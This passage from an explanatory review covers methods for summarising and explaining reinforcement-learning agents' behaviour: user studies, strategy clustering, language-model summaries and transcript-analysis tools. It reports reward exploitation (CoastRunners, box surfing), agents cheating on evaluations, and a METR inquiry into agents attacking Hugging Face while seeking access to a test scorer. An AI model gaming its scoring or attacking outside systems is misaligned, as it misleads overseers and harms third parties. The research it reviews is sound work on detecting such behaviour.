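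Clips chosen using the best model still didn't significantly outperform eight clips from randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues found that people generalised too far from what they had seen. Those who saw the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse on situations where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging.

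When the researchers added clips so that every strategy appeared, the best model's clips did beat random clips, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random clips that covered every strategy did not significantly beat ordinary random clips (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues conclude that the viewer model and the coverage both help, but the difference between those two p-values is weak evidence that the viewer model contributes. They also accept that inferring a reward can't fully explain how people generalised.

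### When the model and the viewer don't match

Lage and colleagues looked directly at what happens when a summary suits one way of reasoning and the viewer uses the other. They first ran simulations in three domains:

- a 9-by-9 grid of coloured tiles, in which each colour carried a different reward;
- a small Pac-Man maze with one pellet and one ghost;
- a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent reads six measurements from the patient and decides which of two drugs to give, if any.

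The simulated learners usually reconstructed the policy much better from summaries made for their own way of reasoning. Exceptions included Pac-Man, where the reward-inferring learner did about equally well with either summary.

They then tested 147 people on the grid and the HIV simulator. The summaries were still pictures of states and actions, all on one page. The imitation summary for HIV showed separate states, while the reward summary showed short trajectories. Participants used the summaries to predict the agent's action in nine new states. The table gives the share of correct predictions, alongside the simulated learners' results on the same states.

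| Domain and summary | Simulated imitator | Simulated reward-inferrer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, made for imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV, made for reward inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid, made for imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid, made for reward inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Guessing would give 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the grid. In the HIV task, 78 per cent of participants described some form of imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood test, and only one described inferring a reward. They did significantly better with the summary made for imitation.

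In the grid, 27 per cent of participants described reasoning from rewards, 15 per cent described imitation, and the other answers were too vague to classify. Those who reasoned from rewards were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who imitated. But the choice of summary made no significant difference, either overall or among those who reasoned from rewards. Matching the summary to the viewer therefore helped in one of the two domains.

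Even the HIV result probably overstates how much a mismatch hurts performance. Lage and colleagues chose the summaries and test states so that the simulated learners would do well with a matching summary and badly with the other. Across the unseen HIV states, the simulated imitator scored 0.89 with its own summary and 0.76 with the one made for reward inference. On the nine states that people saw, it scored 0.67 and 0.33, a much wider gap. Each condition also used only one summary, so the result may partly reflect which examples it contained.

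The evidence that people reason differently in different domains is stronger, although it comes from their own descriptions of their reasoning. Lage and colleagues suggest that people resort to imitation when a domain is unfamiliar. Another likely reason is that planning requires knowing what each action will do. This is easy to see on a grid, but participants in the HIV task saw unfamiliar measurements under disguised names and had little idea how a drug would change those measurements.

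A viewer can also choose the right kind of reasoning but apply it to the wrong features. Some participants thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although, according to the instructions, only the colours of the tiles affected its movements.

### Teaching people what a robot will do

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have since developed the reward-based approach in a series of studies on small grid worlds. Participants learn which features affect the robot's reward, watch demonstrations and then draw the route they think the robot would take on new maps.

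The most informative clips for an algorithm may not be the best ones for a person. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) showed 54 people two or three demonstrations per domain. People who saw the most informative demonstrations, chosen by SCOT, drew the best route on 61 per cent of tests, compared with 65 per cent for moderately informative demonstrations and 67 per cent for the least informative ones. These differences were not significant, but their order is the reverse of what the theory predicts. People also tended to rate the more informative sets as less informative. Lee and colleagues suspect that SCOT packed too much information into too few examples. In a second experiment, with 108 people, demonstrations that had less visual clutter and were more similar from one to the next raised scores on the hardest tests from 31 to 45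 per cent.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the alternatives with which the program compares each demonstration. The standard method changes one action on the robot's route, then lets the robot continue optimally. The robot can then avoid some mud only to cross more of it later, which nobody would expect if it dislikes mud. Their program instead samples rewards that the viewer might currently believe the robot has, and works out the route the viewer would expect under each. It then selects the demonstration that rules out the most remaining possibilities. If the viewer has just seen a two-step detour around mud, a good next example might show the robot crossing mud to avoid a four-step detour.

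In a study with 216 participants, this had no significant effect on overall accuracy. It raised scores on hard tests from 37 to 44 per cent and lowered them on easy tests from 90 to 83 per cent. Participants also found the demonstrations more mentally demanding. Lee and colleagues suggest one possible reason, that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected.

The clearest improvement came from testing people along the way. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), the program keeps a large set of rewards that the viewer might think the agent is pursuing, and adjusts the weight on each after every demonstration and test answer. When someone makes a mistake, the program shows the right route, then gives another demonstration and test on the same point.

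The study had 206 participants and measured regret, which is how much less reward a participant's route would earn than the robot's best route. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations chosen in advance and 0.24 with the full teaching loop, which is 43 per cent lower. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in both conditions, so people didn't improve simply because they saw more. Most of the improvement was in the harder of the two domains. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the conditions.

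This result supports adapting to the viewer, but it doesn't show that the model of the viewer was responsible, because corrections and practice may have helped by themselves. A third group, which received tests and corrections but no follow-up lessons, had an average regret of 0.29, not significantly different from either of the other two groups.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried two other classroom techniques. Some participants explained their predictions, while others also corrected wrong routes. According to the thesis abstract, these exercises improved how well people remembered the policy a day or so later, but the differences were not significant. Only 39 people took part, and 30 returned for the second test.

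Narayan's records of how people reasoned are more useful. Of 25 participants who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and only 2 mainly copied earlier examples. In 2021, Lee and colleagues also found that more comments described inferring a reward than imitating. Inferring a reward was described in 32 per cent of comments in the experiment with two or three demonstrations per domain, and in 68 per cent in the one with five. They acknowledge that their tutorials may have encouraged this reasoning by explaining that the reward was a weighted sum of features.

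### Reconstruction compared with importance scores

Importance scores and reward inference can favour opposite kinds of moment. A score based on Q-values ranks a decision higher when the gap between the options is larger, but close decisions reveal the most about how an agent weighs one thing against another. Suppose c is 2.5 in the mud example and the robot can't turn back once it has chosen a route. The two options differ in return by only 1 in the long detour and by 1.5 in the crossing. A choice between dry routes of 4 and 20 steps has a gap of 16, so the score would rank it far higher, even though it reveals nothing about how the robot weighs mud.

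The methods also differ in what they require:

| | Importance score | Reward inference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The agent's Q-values are roughly right | The agent is optimal for a reward made of known features, and the viewer can infer it and plan | The viewer generalises from similar states, and the program knows what counts as similar |
| Access | Q-values, or action probabilities in some versions | The features, usually their weights, and a model of the environment | The agent's actions in a large set of states |
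| Computation | One pass through the agent's play for HIGHLIGHTS | Inequalities for all candidate demonstrations, then a search for a small set | New predictions for every candidate each time the summary grows |

Finding the best summary can be hard even for a simple imitator. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that the problem is NP-hard for a learner that copies actions using a linear rule, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The paper also gives a fast method for finding an approximately optimal summary.

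Reward inference works best when a developer can list all the possible demonstrations. The delivery domain that Lee and colleagues used in 2021 had 25,600. There is no comparably short list for an Atari agent that sees raw pixels, so a developer would have to search a sample of its play and could miss the most informative demonstrations.

Another difficulty is that the standard methods assume the teacher knows both the true reward and how the learner reasons, as *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2021) points out. A developer who knows the reward could just tell people what it is, but Lee and colleagues argued in 2022 that people may struggle to work out behaviour from a list of numbers, especially when there are many features or when a feature is as hard to define as aggressive driving. They cite earlier research suggesting that people understand a policy better when they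 get demonstrations as well as the numbers. Their later paper, *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025), is about using the two together.

For a trained agent, the developer knows the reward used in training but not whether the policy is optimal for it. If the robot takes the long detour because it never learned the short route, a viewer will wrongly conclude that mud carries a large penalty. If its mistakes are inconsistent, no value of c will fit all the clips. An imitation summary avoids both problems because it relies on the agent's actual actions, including its mistakes, and needs no reward. But it does little to help the viewer predict the agent's actions in situations unlike those in the summary.

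## From clips to a description of the strategy

However the clips are chosen, the viewer still has to infer the agent's strategy from them by grouping similar trajectories, finding what each group has in common and describing when the agent behaves in each way. Software can do much of this work, and it can use hundreds of episodes, whereas a person would watch a handful of clips.

### Clusters and rules in StarCraft II

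In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022), Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues automated most of the process for a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent commands a small army and has to destroy an enemy command centre. Obstacles may block the direct route, and artillery may defend the building. On the way the agent can capture other buildings. The Starport is the most useful of these because it provides aircraft that the enemy can't shoot down.

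The researchers recorded 1,000 episodes from each of three agents. One had learned by reinforcement learning, one acted at random, and one was an "expert" that followed rules they had written by hand. Since they knew the expert's real strategy, they could check the method's output against it. The method has five steps:

1. **Features.** A program describes every moment of play with 51 features. Of these, 25 cover the situation (such as whether there is a Starport) and 26 cover the agent's behaviour (such as whether its ground troops are advancing on the command centre).
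2. **Comparison.** The program turns each episode into a list of numbers. For the situation, it adds up how often each feature was present, giving slightly more weight to earlier moments. For behaviour, it measures how closely one action follows another, so attacking and then retreating looks different from retreating and then attacking.
3. **Clustering.** It merges similar episodes into larger and larger groups. It then picks the number of groups, from 2 to 10, that gives the tightest and best-separated clusters. Both the expert and the trained agent ended up with four.
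4. **Candidate rules.** For each cluster, it fills in two templates: "when C is true, the agent goes on to do A for the next d steps" and "the agent does A until G is true". A rule can still count if the agent does A only 70 per cent of the time, because trained agents rarely do anything without exception.
5. **Scoring.** It ranks the rules by how much better they fit the cluster than they fit the random agent.

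If a rule holds in a share p of the cluster's episodes and a share q of the random agent's, and p is at least as large as q, its score is:

p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

The program scores single features in the same way. In every episode of one expert cluster, for example, the expert obtained aircraft and got close to the command centre. The random agent obtained aircraft in only 5 per cent of its episodes but got close to the command centre in half of them, so the first feature scores about 3 and the second only 0.7. Without this comparison, the description would include many things that happen to almost any agent.

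The rules for the expert's clusters matched the hand-written ones well. They included attacking the command centre directly when nobody defended it, and leaving the ground troops where they were while the aircraft attacked. However, the program started with features suited to describing these rules, because Sequeira and colleagues had used the expert's rules to help decide which features to include, which they couldn't have done for an agent whose strategy was unknown.

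The trained agent was harder to describe. Its largest cluster held 535 of the 900 episodes analysed. In the replays, the agent's troops often captured one building and then wandered, apparently avoiding the enemy. The search found no rule to explain the wandering, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent was indecisive. That may be right, but the agent could also have been following a rule that the 51 features and two templates couldn't express.

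### Summaries written by a language model

In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to find and name patterns. They worked with MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent might, for example, have to find a key and unlock a door.

For each agent, a program records 50 episodes and turns every observation and action into text, such as the positions of the objects in view followed by "turn left", along with the reward collected so far. It puts these records into a prompt with a description of the environment, instructions for reading the text and a request for a concise summary of the agent's policy. GPT-4 Turbo then writes ten summaries. The program converts each summary into a vector that represents its meaning, averages the ten vectors and selects the summary whose vector is fifth closest to the average. Admoni and colleagues found that the closest summaries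 tended to be too general and the furthest too specific.

Some of the resulting claims are easy to check. According to the summary of one door-unlocking agent, its episodes lasted 15 to 25 steps on average, and a separate count over 500 episodes gave an average of 20.25. The summary of a second agent, which could see only a 3-by-3 area, described it as following a "right-wall method". That claim is harder to verify because an agent could make similar movements without having learned any such rule.

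Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning evaluated the summaries, with three students assigned to each agent. They first watched about two minutes of video and wrote their own summaries. Admoni and colleagues broke these into points and found that, on average, 81 per cent also appeared in the language model's summary, counting a partial match as half. The experts then judged the points that only the language model had made. Counting these and the earlier matches, the experts considered 82 per cent of its points correct. All three experts assigned to one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls".

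These averages don't show how much the experts disagreed. For the first door-unlocking agent, the summary covered 50 per cent of one expert's points and 92 per cent of another's. The experts had also seen only video, so they could have accepted a false claim about the agent's reasons if it matched what they saw.

The user study had 192 participants and compared the written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Participants watched two minutes of an agent's play and then saw both kinds of summary. Most of them (75.5 per cent) said the written one was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, and it received higher ratings on every measure.

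In a second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of summary for any of the three agents. For the agent with the 3-by-3 view, however, people who read the text were significantly more confident.

The preference is easy to understand, because the text spares people the work of interpreting the video. One participant liked that the summary explained why the agent turned at odd moments, and another believed it had revealed some of the agent's "code". But GPT-4 Turbo had received only descriptions of what the agent saw, did and earned, so any reasons in the summary were guesses. The 75.5 per cent is evidence that people liked these summaries, but not that the summaries were true or that people who read them could predict what the agent would do.

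### Predicting the next action before and after reading

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested prediction directly. Their explanations are local, meaning each covers one decision. They train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the agent. For a given state, they take the path of tests that leads to the agent's action and have a language model put it into words. If the path includes tests for unexplored rooms but none for rubble, the agent is probably exploring.

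The setting was a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Each of 29 participants watched part of an agent's trajectory, without knowing its strategy, and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation and predicted again. The study compared explanations based on the tree ("Path") with four alternatives:

| Comparison | What participants read | Odds of a correct prediction with Path, relative to this |
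|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4.0 times as high |
| State | A language model's explanation based on examples of the agent's states and actions | 14.2 times as high |
| Template | The tree's tests, written out by a fixed template | 18.1 times as high |
| Human | An explanation by a human expert | No significant difference |

Path explanations improved people's predictions, at least in this small study. The other ratios are more worrying because, if Path beat State by more than it beat no explanation, State explanations probably made people's predictions worse. Zhang and colleagues don't report a direct test of this.

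People did not notice the problem. Participants who compared explanations side by side showed no significant preference for Path over State. In interviews, some acknowledged that a State explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of some other agent. Participants also marked statements they thought were false, but there was no significant relationship between the statements they marked and the ones that were actually false.

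A separate test with GPT-4 suggests why the State explanations went wrong. Zhang and colleagues picked states in which an agent that prioritises exploring and one that prioritises rescue would take the same action now but different actions next. They had written the agents' rules, so they knew the right answers. For the exploring agent, GPT-4 named the strategy correctly in 90 per cent of 20 states when given the decision path, and in none when given examples of states and actions.

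For the rescuing agent, GPT-4 was right 60 per cent of the time with the examples and 70 per cent with no information about the agent's past behaviour. It tended to describe any agent on a rescue mission as putting rescue first, which was correct whenever the agent did so. A test of only agents with the obvious strategy would have made these explanations look fairly good.

The Path method needs a structured list of inputs and can't work from raw images. Its explanations describe the tree, which may not make decisions the same way as the agent.

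### Defining a behaviour as a number

A description such as "this car tailgates" is hard to test until someone specifies what counts as tailgating. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour as any function that takes a policy and returns a number:

m : Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of possible policies, and a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. They want the definition to cover patterns of action that recur across episodes, vary in degree and apply only in certain situations. One of their examples is a music recommender that plays *The Final Countdown* for 10 per cent of requests. Each choice may be fine on its own, so explaining one would not reveal the problem.

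For tailgating, they suggest collecting situations in which the car is close to the one in front and averaging 1 − π(slow down | o), where o is what the agent observes. If the agent's probability of slowing down is 0.9, 0.3 and 0 in three such situations, the measure is the average of 0.1, 0.7 and 1, which is 0.6. Computing this doesn't require running the agent, and the same measure can be applied to another policy or to the same policy at different points in its training.

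Writing the formula down also exposes its faults. This one counts every action except slowing down as tailgating, even changing lanes to avoid the vehicle in front. Rachum and colleagues discuss similar problems with overtaking. A measure built from situations 20 metres behind another car could miss a policy that pulls out at 10 metres. A policy may also never reach the chosen situations, in which case its action probabilities there mean little. The paper proposes ways to explain behaviours defined like this but doesn't implement them, so there is no evidence yet on whether they help people.

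### Reading the transcripts of language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that act as agents, for example by writing and running code over many steps. Such an agent's trajectory is a transcript of its messages, commands and their results. The transcript needs no captions because it is already text, but it can be far too long to read.

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool for this problem, built at the research organisation Transluce. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a language model reads each transcript separately and answers a question about it, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A second step groups the answers, for instance by cause. SySLLM and the StarCraft study follow the same order, but with Docent a person usually chooses the behaviour to look for. Transluce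 reports that some users apply Docent to rollouts from reinforcement-learning training to find unwanted behaviour.

Vague questions are a problem here too, and people disagree about what counts as flattery or cheating. Transluce therefore provides tools that turn a loose description into detailed instructions for the language model, and lets people add their own judgements of particular runs.

*Introducing Docent* reports an early finding made with Docent from transcripts of the InterCode benchmark, in which GPT-4o tried to use software packages that were missing from its environment. When the researchers added the packages, the share of tasks it solved rose from 68.6 to 78 per cent. This improvement is much stronger evidence than the transcripts alone that the missing packages had lowered the agent's score.

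Government evaluators use similar tools. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used them to find agents cheating on its tests (*Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*). Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe Transect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. They worry that an analyst who can freely choose the language model, the categories and the unit of analysis may reach a finding that nobody else can reproduce. Transect therefore uses categories that the analyst defines beforehand and can reuse for every run of the same kind of test. It also links each label to the place in the transcript it came from.

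The method was tried on a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The run produced about 13 million tokens (short pieces of text), most of them from sub-agents. Opus 4.7 also sorted each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, into one of ten research activities or "other". It gave 82 per cent of the outputs the same label all five times. Only two outputs were labelled "hypothesising", compared with 56 labelled "reflecting".

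Pilditch and colleagues think it's possible that the agent hardly came up with ideas. But each output could have only one label, so the model may have missed ideas that came up in the middle of other work. They also point out that labels can be consistent and still be wrong, and they had no human labels for comparison.

### Plausible but false descriptions

A description can fit every clip and still be wrong about the policy, because agents with different policies may act alike in all the situations the clips show. GPT-4 made this kind of error when it described the exploring agent as clearing rubble to reach victims. That was a sensible explanation for each move, but it wasn't why the agent made them.

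Researchers can be misled too. In the StarCraft study, one of the trained agent's clusters held 205 episodes and another held only two. Some of the rules listed for the two-episode cluster are reported to hold in 96 or 85 per cent of its episodes, which is impossible with two. Those rules fit the larger cluster, in which the agent lost all its troops, so Sequeira and colleagues appear to have swapped the two sets. They still found the rules listed for the larger cluster consistent with the replays they had watched, though those rules probably came from just two episodes.

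One way to check a description is to write it from some episodes and test it on others. Sequeira and colleagues set aside 100 of each agent's 1,000 episodes for evaluation, though the rules they discuss come from the other 900. But more clips of the same kind won't help if the rival descriptions agree on all of them. To tell an exploring agent from a rescuing one, the researcher needs clips with both rubble in view and a room still to explore. Rachum and colleagues mention an existing tool, ASQ-IT, that could help because it lets people specify a situation and plays matching clips from recorded runs. If no recorded run contains the right situation, someone has to create it.

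The test is also much stricter if the researcher fixes the prediction in advance and makes it specific enough to fail. Almost any behaviour could fit "the agent prioritises rescue", so a better prediction is "the agent will clear visible rubble before entering a new room in at least nine cases out of ten". A behaviour measure like Rachum and colleagues' serves the same purpose if the researcher chooses the situations and the threshold before looking at the results. The prediction should also be one that other agents would not meet. Almost any agent could "move forward when the path is clear", which is why the StarCraft method compares each rule with random play. Comparing it with another trained agent would be a stricter test.

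Independent readers can catch a description that depends on one person's interpretation, but only if they haven't already seen it. Admoni and colleagues' experts wrote their own summaries before seeing any of the language model's points, so the overlap between the two is fairly convincing. Their later judgements are weaker evidence, because the experts were then deciding whether to agree with the model's claims. Five runs of one language model, as in the Transect example, are even less independent.

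Even readers who work separately may share an assumption, such as that an agent on a rescue mission will put rescue first. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests an easy way to detect this: have a reader describe the agent from the task instructions alone. If that description is much the same as the one based on the clips, the clips added very little.

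## Kinds of strategy that inspection has uncovered

Researchers have used clips, event counts and transcripts to identify several kinds of strategy in trained agents. Some findings are much more secure than others, mainly because only some researchers then tested the agent in a situation where rival explanations predicted different behaviour.

### Priorities and limitations

Viewers' conclusions about an agent are easiest to check when researchers have deliberately given it a particular priority or weakness. Huber and colleagues did this with their Pac-Man agents by altering the rewards, and Sequeira and Gervasio did it with their three Frogger agents by changing a few settings. The good Frogger agent could see cars up to 60 pixels to either side and 40 pixels above or below, while the overcautious agent could see them up to 140 and 120 pixels away. The water-avoiding agent saw as far as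 the good one, but its penalty for dying in the river was 50 times the usual penalty and twice the size of the reward for reaching a lily pad on the far side.

Records of 2,000 test games per agent show how these settings affected play:

| Agent | Average level reached | Deaths in the river | Deaths from cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
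| Overcautious | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Water-avoiding | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The overcautious agent had the same rewards as the good agent, but its input gave only the direction of a car and not its distance, so a distant car looked the same as a near one. It lost the fewest lives to cars, which a viewer might mistake for a sign that it gave more weight to safety than the other agents did.

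Sequeira and Gervasio asked viewers where each agent spent most of its time and where it needed more practice. The options were the river, the road and two strips of grass. They compared the answers with the game records, again on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. For the overcautious agent, viewers who saw moments when it was uncertain were nearly right about where it spent its time (0.04), but those who saw rare situations were badly wrong (0.77). Viewers who saw a mixture of its best and worst moments were nearly right about where it needed practice (0.03).

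Viewers could also tell where the water-avoiding agent spent its time, with a mismatch of only 0.03 when they saw its worst moments. They were much worse at judging where it needed practice, with mismatches from 0.44 to 0.80 across the 11 kinds of summary. These figures probably understate how well the viewers did, because the answer key was based on deaths in each region and this agent never died in the river. A viewer who noticed the real problem and chose the river would therefore have had a larger mismatch.

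Even a viewer who noticed that the agent avoided water couldn't have known why. Sequeira and Gervasio had given this agent the larger penalty and had also started its Q-values at 0 instead of 5,000. High starting values encourage an agent to explore, because actions it has not yet tried look promising. The agent may have stayed on the bank because it had learned to avoid the river, because it had never discovered the lily pads, or for both reasons. Training one agent with only the larger penalty and another with only the lower starting values would help separate these explanations.

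### Exploiting the reward

Most people would say the aim of the video game CoastRunners is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it drove in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. While doing this, it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

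The agent scored 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally, although someone who saw only a few seconds of this behaviour might think it couldn't steer. The score without the video would also have been misleading, because it looks like the result of excellent racing. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced.

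DeepMind (2020), another AI company, treats the targets as an example of reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to its goal so that it learns more easily. Such rewards can change which policy is best, unless they are "potential-based", meaning that they take this form:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ gives each state a score, such as how far along the course the boat is, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in that score. If the boat circles back to where it started, its gains and losses cancel (ignoring discounting), so it gets no net reward for the loop. The targets in CoastRunners give reward again every time they reappear, so circling brought more reward than finishing.

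OpenAI describes no follow-up experiment, such as stopping the targets from reappearing to see whether the boat would leave the lagoon. The explanation is still convincing, because the researchers knew exactly what earned the agent points and could see it collecting them.

Agents can also take advantage of quirks in a simulator. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 point at each step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game nobody scored and the seekers couldn't move, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents received no reward for using the objects, but they went through six strategies:

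1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million games, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and "surfed" it to the shelter.
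6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building a shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Box surfing works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. If an agent grabs the box it is standing on, the box moves with it. This differs from the boat race, because the seekers were still doing what the designers wanted, which was to find the hiders. They had just found a way to do it that the designers hadn't anticipated. (Unexpected strategies don't always exploit a flaw. In Breakout, for instance, digging a tunnel through the bricks is simply a good way to play.)

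To track these changes, Baker and colleagues recorded how far agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Once hiders had learned to build shelters, they moved and locked boxes much more during the preparation period. When seekers learned to surf, box movement in the main part of the game rose only slightly, which could have had many causes. These measurements probably wouldn't have revealed surfing, though they could show roughly when it began once somebody had seen it. The hiders' response is stronger evidence that surfing was a real strategy, because it's hard to see why they would lock every box unless loose boxes had become a threat.

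The rewards were not a reliable guide either, because the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to defend against surfing. Baker and colleagues attribute this to teams of one or two hiders, which often did not have time to lock everything. They also expect watching agents to become an impractical way to evaluate them as environments become larger and more open-ended. They propose testing specific abilities instead, such as whether an agent remembers objects it can no longer see.

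Language-model agents may also try to exploit the way their work is scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined why OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber-security test in July 2026 (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in information about the test's automated scorer or access to it, and understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but they relied heavily on AI agents they considered unreliable and had no time to check the motive labels in detail.

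### Pursuing a stand-in for the goal

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. The levels vary widely, but the coin is always at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels like these, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The agents learned to reach it competently, but when the researchers put the coin in random places, they generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to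 pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on.

Clips from ordinary levels could not have revealed this. An agent whose goal is to reach the coin and an agent whose goal is to go right both run to the right-hand end of the level, where reaching the coin ends the game. No method of choosing clips would have helped, because the two goals never led to different actions in the recordings.

Moving the coin reveals the difference, but an agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. They also counted agents that died or got stuck separately from those that missed the coin and reached the end, since only the second group had kept their skills and pursued the wrong goal. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than expected for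 an invisible coin, so they may not have ignored it completely.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, found a similarly small difference. Its agent had trained on 100,000 levels and got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck, rather than from looking for the coin. When the agent missed the coin, it went past it and kept moving to the right.

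Langosco and colleagues found that the agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere at test time. The fix worked less well in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner. It kept heading for the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area during training.

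Agents that ran to the end of a level might have learned either to go right or to go to the wall, since the coin was next to a wall in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to separate these two explanations and concluded that the agents had learned to go right.

They also found that different parts of the agent had learned different stand-ins for the coin. These agents have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value a location. A behaviour summary that selects clips of such an agent by estimated value may therefore show moments that matter for a goal the actor isn't pursuing.

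Colour, like location, can replace the intended goal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line was in its way. The agent had apparently learned to look for something yellow rather than for a line, though both descriptions fit its behaviour in training equally well.

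An agent can also learn to treat a means as an end. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent often still gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

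### Dividing work in a team

A team's score does not show how its members divide the work. This is true even of very strong teams, such as the agents that Jaderberg and colleagues trained to play Capture the Flag, which Baker and colleagues cited in 2019 as an example of better-than-human play.

Baker and colleagues looked at how their agents shared the work in hide-and-seek. Hiders often each brought a box to the shelter site. When they had to lock boxes to prevent surfing, teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Baker and colleagues conclude that the larger teams were dividing the labour.

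The percentages are weak evidence of coordination, because two hiders who ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. One could test for coordination by comparing these teams with hiders who cannot see each other. If hiders who can see their teammates are less likely to go for the same box, they are probably taking each other into account. All the agents used the same network and differed only in what they observed, so any division of labour can't have come from fixed roles in separate policies. Agents with separate networks went through the same six stages but needed more training.

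Clips are awkward for studying teams, because viewers have to follow several agents at once and remember who did what. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) replace the clips with a diagram of which agents completed each task and in what order. They designed it for decentralised teams, in which each agent acts on its own limited view of the surroundings and the agents share no clock.

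Suppose three robots on a rescue mission complete these tasks, some of them jointly:

- Robot 1 does A, then C, then D.
- Robot 2 does B, then C.
- Robot 3 does A, then D.

The program takes one robot at a time. It adds a point for each new task, or adds the robot's name to the point if the task is already there. It draws an arrow from each task to the next one the robot did. Finally, it removes any arrow that the others make unnecessary. For example, it removes Robot 3's arrow from A to D, because the arrows from A to C and from C to D already show that A came before D.

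The finished diagram (a Hasse diagram) shows that A and B both came before C, which came before D. It also shows that robots 1 and 3 worked together on A and D, and robots 1 and 2 on C. There is no arrow between A and B because the robots' records don't show which came first.

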